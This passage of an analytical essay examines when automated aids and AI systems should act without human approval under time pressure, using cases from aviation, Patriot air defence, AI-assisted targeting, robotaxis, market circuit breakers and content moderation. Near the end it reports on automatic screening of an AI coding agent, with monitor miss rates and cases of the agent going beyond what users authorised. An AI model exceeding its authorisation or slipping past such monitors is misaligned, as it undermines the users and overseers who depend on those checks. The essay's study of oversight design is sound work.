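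| Condition | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | General-purpose AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Predicted path meets mapped ground | A high reading from one sensor | Any conclusion the model reaches |
| Known safe action | Roll upright and climb | Nose down, which is dangerous near the ground | Depends on the case |
| Low cost if wrong | Usually a brief interruption | Possibly fatal | Anything from trivial to irreversible |
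| Tested for the job | Over 2,500 automatic recoveries | Not with all the alarms that crews would face | Often broad tests with few examples of any one emergency |
| Control returned | Once clear of the ground | Could push again after each correction | Only useful if the action can be undone |

The medical adviser's main difficulty is choosing a safe action. Flight software can respond to a dive without identifying its cause, because rolling upright and climbing is right whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost. When a patient's blood pressure falls, the medical adviser has to identify the cause, because fluids that help a patient who is bleeding can harm one whose heart is failing.

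Even aircraft lose this advantage when the problem gets slightly broader. Air Force Magazine reports that the companion system for avoiding other aircraft selects one of nine manoeuvres and coordinates its choice with the other aircraft, because just pulling up could cause a collision. Small civilian aircraft climb less well than fighters, so the FAA VAIL Project's design selects between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Engineers have to test each additional option.

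Returning control quickly isn't always essential. In December 2025, Garmin Autoland made its first emergency landing in service after a small turboprop, a Beechcraft King Air, lost cabin pressure. AIN (2026) reports that the system engaged automatically and that the pilots, who had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, left it on. They had minutes to take over if it did something wrong. One landing is little evidence of reliability, though, even for a system installed on around 1,700 aircraft (RTTNews, *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real World Emergency Landing After In Flight Crisis*).

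A very accurate adviser might deserve authority without meeting all five conditions, since the comparison of harms depends only on how often it is wrong and how much damage results. But engineers could estimate those numbers for Auto GCAS because it met the conditions. An adviser that answers any question has no single error rate, and its accuracy on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to its accuracy in an emergency, when nobody has time to check its advice.

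An organisation can instead give the adviser authority over one action. For example, a security model might be allowed to disconnect a laptop from the network only if a separate monitor detects a program rapidly encrypting the user's files. The trigger is narrow, a technician can reconnect the laptop in minutes, and engineers can rehearse the attack thousands of times. The model would still need human approval before deleting an account or shutting down a hospital's records system.

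## Air defence and targeting: forced deadlines and chosen ones

An air-defence crew can't postpone the deadline set by an incoming missile, so it may need a machine that fires unless someone stops it. An officer choosing buildings to bomb may also have a deadline, but sometimes only because their own side wants to hit many targets quickly. In those cases, the officer's commanders may be able to allow more time.

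### How a crew supervises a Patriot battery

The US Army's Patriot system fires interceptors at enemy aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew then judge whether it is hostile and whether the rules allow them to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve firing (an approval mode), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it (a veto mode). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

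Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and early guidance was for crews not to use it. The Army began to rely on the mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because people are too slow to carry out each step of a ballistic missile interception.

According to a Department of Defense history, computers directed the batteries' responses early in that war, and soldiers had no role in deciding whether to fire. Some units later switched to a manual mode in which operators made that decision. But Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode too much.

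### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called this a substantial success. But the batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

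The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its faulty transponder didn't identify it as friendly. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the British inquiry considered those criteria far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

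According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, which encouraged them not to use the full minute. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules.

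Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any shot. Hawley explains that batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, the system reported a missile that didn't exist, apparently because of radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the reported missile.

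The new safeguard worked like an approval mode, except that one order both prepared the launcher and approved the shot. A designer who adds a hold to an AI aid should therefore separate the command to prepare from the command to approve.

A press account in the AI Incident Database adds that two batteries had identified the aircraft as a missile. Batteries with the same software, or the same interference, can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement may have looked like stronger confirmation than it was.

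The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and 69% of its reports would be right. At the same error rate, 99% would have been right if the enemy had fired 400 missiles.

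By the earlier rule for choosing between acting and holding, firing automatically, without a check, is better with nine missiles only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than about twice as bad as letting a missile through. With 400 missiles, that threshold rises to about 98 times as bad.

An Army general described the job of air defence crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for Iraq, and it recommended more operator control. Hawley agrees that people can't keep up with a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, but warns that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice.

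Too much control can also be dangerous. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often no time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against them.

### What US policy allows

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out US policy on these weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it.

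The directive waives this senior review for some defensive systems that an operator supervises. To qualify, a system must fire at objects, not people, and must intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a base or on a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard. The other requirements still apply. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and if it can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt the operator for input.

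These conditions limit what the weapon may attack, what it may defend and when. But the directive also waives the review for supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, without requiring the attack to be time-critical. This second waiver is harder to justify by a shortage of time alone.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the White House told the Pentagon in a 2026 memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days. Anyone relying on the waiver should therefore check that the 2023 wording still applies.

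According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", merely having a person watch a system in veto mode might be enough. The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI.

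### How many targets, and how long to check them

Officers who select targets in advance don't face an incoming missile, but AI can give them far more targets to check. Tech Brew reported a claim by a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces that one system used in Gaza could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. These figures don't measure how many of the targets Israel struck or how long anyone spent checking each one.

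It does suggest how much checking could grow. If an officer needs two hours per target, checking 50 targets a year takes 100 hours, while checking 100 a day would occupy 25 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army that adds the AI system without adding the officers causes its own surge of targets, which its existing officers won't have time to check.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). His statement is an official account of who gave approval, but it doesn't show how well they checked.

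Cooper didn't name the tools. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but we can't infer from this how long each review took, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have checked many of the targets before the war.

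### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 157 people, most of them students, according to CIGI. A preliminary Pentagon report found that the United States had bombed the school unintentionally, according to a New York Times story summarised by Newswav.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* says the preliminary investigation blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, and that any role for Maven remains unconfirmed. None of these accounts cites a finding that AI caused the strike.

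The school had shared a compound with an Iranian military base until 2016. At the time of the strike, the school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps. A check against current public information could probably have found the error in minutes, and the military had about ten years to correct its records before the war. The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source would have helped only if that source was up to date, because an old database could have confirmed the mistake.

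The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a congressional hearing on military AI for 16 September. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the military. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. The experiments on hurried checking support that warning, but the warning isn't a finding about any particular strike.

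### Somalia after 2017

The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased after the US military began using AI in targeting and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

AI may not have caused the increase. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The number of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018, by U.S. Africa Command's count. Even if each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, total harm would have risen by about a third. To separate the effect of AI from these changes, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven aided remains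 classified.

Africa Command's replies to earlier allegations don't settle this, because both came years before the new analysis. The command acknowledged civilian casualties in a 2019 review, and a spokesman told The Intercept in 2020 that it was assessing allegations from Airwars and looking again at several it had already assessed.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, near the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle people had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm worker called Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never published the results of a second review. No published official finding links the strike to AI.

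Militaries may not keep the records that would answer such questions. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without those records, nobody can calculate how often the AI's recommendations were wrong in combat.

### The case for less autonomy at high tempo

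The argument for giving an aid less authority as tempo rises has four premises:

1. Hurried people check less well.
2. Unusual conditions make the aid wrong more often.
3. Nobody can undo the harm from a wrong strike.
4. The people in charge could lower the tempo.

If all four are true, a commander should slow down and require a full check instead of letting the aid do more.

The experiments on AI advice and the queue of unreviewed cases both support the claim that checks get worse, but neither shows how much worse they get in war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about time-constrained, high-pressure military operations or about how people use AI under stress.

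The Tornado, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, happened to match criteria written for missiles, which illustrates how unusual conditions cause errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that AI models behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training. It adds that current proposals would extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities, where conditions vary much more.

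A strike can do irreversible harm beyond the people it kills. Summers explains that in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike on a correctly identified commander might still turn a country against a peace settlement that needs its support, so a decision aid can identify a target correctly and still be wrong to recommend the strike.

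To see how much each premise matters, suppose a wrong strike causes a loss of 1,000 and failing to strike a genuine target causes a loss of 100. Under surge conditions, the aid is wrong 10% of the time. As in the earlier example, a full check catches 80% of the aid's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct recommendations, while a hurried check catches 20% and wrongly rejects 10%. The table compares the best immediate option with a full check, before counting any loss from delay.

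| Situation | Best option without waiting | Its expected loss | Loss with a full check | Most that waiting can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three premises true | Hurried check | 89 | 24.5 | 64.5 |
| Hurry doesn't weaken the check | Quick check, as good as a full one | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Aid is wrong only 5% of the time | Hurried check | 49.5 | 14.75 | 34.75 |
| A wrong strike costs only 100 | Aid acts alone | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

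If the first three premises are true, waiting for a full check is worthwhile when the harm from the delay is less than 64.5. If errors are much less harmful, even a small delay is not worthwhile and the aid should act alone. If hurry doesn't weaken the check, waiting gains nothing. The fourth premise then determines whether the commander can get the extra time, and what they must give up for it.

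### Three replies

Delay can also kill people. If a missile launcher is about to fire at a city, a commander who spends an hour confirming the target may lose the chance to save anyone. In the example, that loss could easily exceed 64.5. This argument is strongest in air defence, where the person checking can't slow the tempo at all, and much weaker for a fixed building that will still be there tomorrow.

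An opponent may also refuse to slow down. A military that takes an hour to approve a strike will miss launchers that move every ten minutes. Summers argues that Western militaries can't target at machine speed under their present form of oversight, and should redesign it instead of abandoning it.

But Cooper's stated aim, to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", is to gain an advantage, which doesn't necessarily impose a deadline. A side that is faster than its opponent can use some of its lead to check targets. If the enemy needs six hours to move a headquarters and US staff can prepare a strike in one, the staff have up to five hours to check the target before it moves.

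People also make targeting mistakes without AI. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a military aircraft, and the preliminary findings on Minab point to old intelligence. Task & Purpose reports that the retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Critics should therefore compare AI-assisted targeting with what people would have done without it, including their mistakes.

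This is a good reason to use AI to look for errors, for example by searching for schools near every target on a list. It is a weaker reason to shorten the human check, since an AI system can do that search without authority to select targets.

Task & Purpose also quotes the retired general David Deptula, who distinguishes between AI that supports targeting decisions and AI that controls them. That distinction disappears if an officer approves every recommendation because there is no time to examine them.

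### Testing whether a deadline is forced

A deadline is forced if waiting would cause serious harm and the people responsible can't reduce that harm by slowing down. Commanders can test this by asking what they would lose by waiting and who set the pace.

| Decision | What waiting could cost | Who set the pace | Type of deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a missile heading for a base | Lives on the base | The attacker | Forced |
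| Strike a mobile launcher about to fire | The chance to prevent the launch | The opponent | Forced |
| Respond to a vehicle approaching a raid | Soldiers' lives, if it is hostile | Both sides | Forced once the raid begins |
| Bomb a fixed building on a long list | Often little, unless surprise is essential | The attacker's own commanders | Usually chosen |

The raid involves both chosen and forced deadlines. Commanders choose when to send soldiers in, but once the soldiers are on the ground, an approaching vehicle may leave them only seconds to respond. Planners can't remove that deadline, but they can make a mistake less likely, for instance by finding out beforehand which roads farm workers use at night.

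Commanders should ask what they would lose by delaying each strike, not the campaign as a whole. Striking 1,000 targets on the first day may be valuable because it surprises the enemy, but that doesn't make every target urgent. If 50 are launchers that could move and one is a building that has stood for ten years, an officer can put off striking the building until the next day and use the time to check whether it is still a military site.

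## Ways to divide the work differently when tempo rises

An officer who postpones a strike on a fixed building to check the target moves the check to a time when somebody can do it properly, without changing how much autonomy the aid has. Other ways of dividing the work also move human judgement, either to a quieter time or to the cases where it helps most.

### Setting limits beforehand

People who won't have time to check each action during a surge can decide in advance what the aid may do without approval. A doctor might let an aid adjust a patient's drip within a set range and require a phone call for anything outside it. The doctor can then choose the range without hurrying and doesn't have to approve each change within it at the busiest moment.

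A limit does little good if a hurried person can click past it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, a British financial regulator, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares.

Citigroup's software had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains that the order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Traders could override the soft blocks without reading them all. A soft block is another request for approval, and 711 requests at once are too many for anyone to consider. A hard block on the total value of an order would have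 stopped the sale, even if the limit had been 100 times the amount the trader intended to sell, but the software didn't have one.

People may also set their limits too loosely, because every limit means interruptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

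Even a carefully set limit can be wrong for the situation, as the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were in Iraq. Someone therefore has to review the limits when conditions change, preferably before the tempo rises.

### Holding while a person decides

When a case falls outside an aid's limits, the aid can take a safe holding action and wait for a person. This works well if cases arrive one at a time. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many arrive together.

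Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. But the power cut also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

The earlier queue formula shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the remote staff work like one very fast reviewer who can answer 600 requests an hour. If 300 requests arrive an hour, each takes an average of 12 seconds to clear, and about one car is waiting at any moment. If 590 arrive, the average rises to six minutes, and about 59 cars are waiting. If 700 arrive, the number of waiting cars grows by 100 an hour.

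Waiting cars can also block each other, as Stanford CIS noted some robotaxis did, so staff might have to free particular cars first instead of answering each request separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger of hundreds of stalled robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Parking is a much better way to wait than stopping in traffic. The company also began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars then send fewer requests to staff, they will in effect have more autonomy in the conditions that overwhelmed those staff.

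An engineer who tests a holding action on one car could easily miss this problem. The test also has to cover the whole fleet stopping at once while the staff who must release it are already busy.

### Slowing the inflow

Stock exchanges can slow everybody down at once with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The halt gives traders time to reconsider and buyers time to arrive. US exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in a day.

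Those rules didn't help during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was set to make up 9% of trading volume, so it sold faster when other people traded more. Within minutes the Dow fell about 9% and then rebounded, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

The market-wide circuit breaker required a fall of 10%, but even that wouldn't have halted trading, because the rule applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began a couple of minutes later. Both details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms.

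A much shorter halt did occur at 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the futures traded, paused trading in them for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, even though prices were rising.

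CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. It also disputes how much the fund manager was to blame, since the manager made less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall. But CME was defending its own market and urging other exchanges to adopt similar pauses, and prices might have stopped falling without one. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program, but a person reviewing an AI recommendation would need longer.

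### Whether a halt moves the rush earlier

People who expect a halt may hurry to act before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this could happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to repay their loans beforehand. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, they sell to pessimists, who will pay less. This pushes the price down further and makes a halt more likely.

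China's stock market seemed to provide an example in January 2016. On 4 January, the first day of its new circuit breaker, the market hit both triggers. Three days later it hit both again in a session that lasted only 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

| Market | First halt | Closure for the day | What happened after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes, after a 4.5% fall | After a 7.2% fall | Closed for the day after 24 minutes |
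| China, 4 January 2016 | 15 minutes, after a 5% fall | After a 7% fall | Closed for the day after 7 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 15 minutes, after a 7% fall | After a 20% fall | No further halt on any of the four days |

The Chinese rule closely resembled the US rule that failed in 1997. In both, the second trigger was close to the first and ended trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. In the 2020 US rule, the second trigger was a 13% fall, which the market never reached, and it would have halted trading for another 15 minutes.

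The wider evidence is mixed. In the final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues report market data that support their model. But *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 trading interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, likewise found that traders held back before the US halts in 2020. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, those halts made prices more volatile just after trading reopened, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most.

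People may rush to beat a long closure but not a short one, which would explain most of this. A software team that stops accepting AI-written code until Monday might therefore get a lot of it on Friday afternoon, while a one-hour pause would give programmers little reason to hurry.

A pause also has to reduce the work or add capacity to handle it. Suppose a reviewer who can check 30 cases an hour has a backlog of 30, and 20 more arrive each hour. Pausing new cases clears the backlog in one hour instead of three, but 20 cases are then waiting outside. Unless the people who submitted those cases withdraw some of them or another reviewer joins, the pause has mostly moved the queue out of the reviewer's sight. Trading halts in a stock market can work better because the extra time lets new buyers arrive.

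### Choosing what to review

If cases keep coming, reviewers can choose which ones to check. Suppose 100 cases arrive in an hour, the aid is wrong on 5% of them, and there are 60 minutes for review. The loss from an error is 100 in ten of the cases and 5 in the other ninety. Without review, the expected loss is 72.5.

Suppose also that a check lasting t minutes catches a fraction 1 − exp(−t/2) of errors. A 36-second check then catches 26% of errors, and a six-minute check catches 95%.

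| How reviewers use the hour | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds on every case | 18.8 |
| Six minutes on each of the ten costly cases | 47.5 |
| Six minutes on ten cases, four of them costly | 20.4 |
| Six minutes on ten cases chosen at random | 6.9 |
| Six minutes on ten cases, none of them costly | 2.4 |

Reviewing only the ten costly cases prevents two and a half times as much loss as treating every case alike, and is very nearly the best use of the hour. A seventh minute on a costly case would prevent about as much loss as a first minute on an ordinary one, so reviewers should start on the ordinary cases only if they have more than an hour.

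But the gain depends on picking the right cases. If fewer than four of the chosen ten are costly, reviewers would do better to glance at everything. (This assumes that a glance catches something. If it takes a minute just to open a case and understand it, 36 seconds on each would catch nothing.)

The labels can be wrong for the same reason as the recommendation. If an old database lists a school as a warehouse, an aid may recommend the wrong action and mark the case as routine. Sorting by the aid's confidence has a similar weakness, since the aid may be wrong even when its confidence is high.

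Random audits can find such mistakes without taking much time from other reviews. If reviewers spend six minutes of each hour on one randomly chosen case from the other ninety, they have 5.4 minutes left for each of the ten they picked, and the expected loss prevented falls only from 47.5 to 46.9. If five costly cases an hour are hidden among the ninety, then over forty hours, the audits would uncover about two such cases, which should be enough to make a manager ask how the sorting works.

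### Asking the person and the aid separately

A disagreement between a person and an aid can also show which cases need more attention, but only if the person hasn't seen the aid's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI system each decide alone. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

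Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If they make errors independently, the accuracy of the final decision is:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but the first person and the tiebreaker are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the final decision is right 92.8% of the time, and 26% of cases need a tiebreaker.

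Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They combined answers that people had already given without help, rather than having people work through the new procedure. The method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it in 13% of all cases. In those cases, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker sided with the first person only 47% of the time. The formula would predict a better result because it assumes independent errors, but a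 case that misleads an AI often misleads people too.

In every 100 cases, the method rejected about eight fewer correct AI answers than people advised by the AI did, but it accepted about four more wrong ones. It therefore reduces total harm only if accepting a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. When an AI recommends an irreversible action, it might be better to respond to disagreement by holding the action than by asking a tiebreaker.

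The method also takes more work. The first person and the AI can work at the same time, so a case on which they agree needn't take longer than usual. But 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, which is a lot to add during a surge. Reviewers could use the method only for high-stakes cases. If they had ten of those an hour and about three needed a tiebreak, they would have about four and a half minutes per judgement instead of six.

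Very short deadlines may rule out a second person's separate judgement, because that person needs time to look and each judgement has to be good enough to be worth counting. In the hotel-review dataset, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, and three of the seven versions that showed them AI explanations did better than the separate judgements. Berger and colleagues didn't test deadlines, but having only ten seconds to look could make an otherwise capable reviewer nearly as unreliable as the people in that dataset.

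### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

If an action is easy to undo, the aid can act at once and a person can check later. In the earlier example, where the aid is right 95% of the time and a wrong action causes a loss of 100, a full check beforehand gave an expected loss of 2.95, of which 1 came from delay. Doing the same check afterwards removes the delay, but the errors it catches have already done some harm.

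If u is the harm that remains after someone reverses a wrong action, the expected loss becomes 1.95 + 0.04u, and acting first is better when u is less than 25. If a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm, reversing it must therefore remove more than 97.5% of that harm. If a surge doubles the loss from delay, the limit on u rises to 50.

YouTube gave its software more autonomy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it sent many of its human reviewers home. Normally the software flagged videos and people checked them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options, removing only what the remaining reviewers could check or letting software remove more videos without a check. The company chose the second and accepted lower accuracy for suspected violent extremism and danger to children, where it considered missed videos especially harmful.

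YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* puts the previous quarter's removals at 6.1 million. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. The share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%.

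These figures show that accuracy fell, but not by how much. The reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, about twice the previous share. But fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and nobody knows how many of the rest were mistakes. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. If YouTube removed many similar videos without review in the spring of 2020, the number of wrongful removals could be far higher than 161,000. A random audit of removed videos would have given a much better estimate.

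Removing videos quickly did have a benefit. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) quotes YouTube's chief product officer as saying that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Human reviewers working through a backlog would have left some of them up longer.

YouTube also made its mistakes easier to reverse. It assigned extra staff to appeals and generally didn't issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. But reinstating a video doesn't make up for the time it was offline. That delay may hardly matter for a guitar lesson, while a video about an election is of little use if it returns after the vote. In September 2020, YouTube planned to bring back more human review.

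### Screening an agent's actions automatically

AI coding agents combine several of these methods. When Claude Code edits files within a project, it can usually act before a person reviews the edit, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Deleting a production database is much harder to undo. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, so that users no longer had to approve each action.

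How closely the system checks an action depends on how much harm it could do. Reading a file or making an ordinary edit within the project needs no approval. A separate AI model screens most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then examines only the flagged actions more carefully. Users can also set rules in advance that forbid certain actions or require the system to ask first, and Anthropic says these rules apply before the automatic screening.

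Anthropic published error rates for both stages, measured on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the careful second look | 0.4% | 17% |

If 5 actions in every 1,000 are dangerous, the second look prevents about 81 unnecessary blocks per 1,000 actions but lets through about one more dangerous action per 2,000. It is worthwhile if a dangerous action is less than about 155 times as bad as an unnecessary block, which is probably true for most work on a test project but not for work on a company's customer records. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from so few cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

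In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while automatic screening caught 89% of the same commands. The screening blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would therefore have raised the screening's catch rate by less than one percentage point. The screening worked equally well late in a session, when testers did worst.

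The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so a programmer who reads every command carefully might do much better than they did. Anthropic says such a programmer may be worse off with automatic screening, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Users know best what they meant to allow. They also reject plans far more often than single commands, so it may be better to ask them about the plan and leave hundreds of routine commands to the automatic screening. When the screening blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

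## Who changes the level of autonomy, and on what signal

When Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, its level of autonomy changes in the middle of a job. Engineers call it adaptive automation when the division of work between person and machine changes during operation according to a criterion someone has set.

A change without such a criterion doesn't count. Inagaki describes pilots who had prepared for an automatic landing when a controller sent them to another runway because of strong winds. That runway lacked the equipment for one, so they had to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. The division of work changed, but not because anyone was trying to make the landing safer or the workload more manageable.

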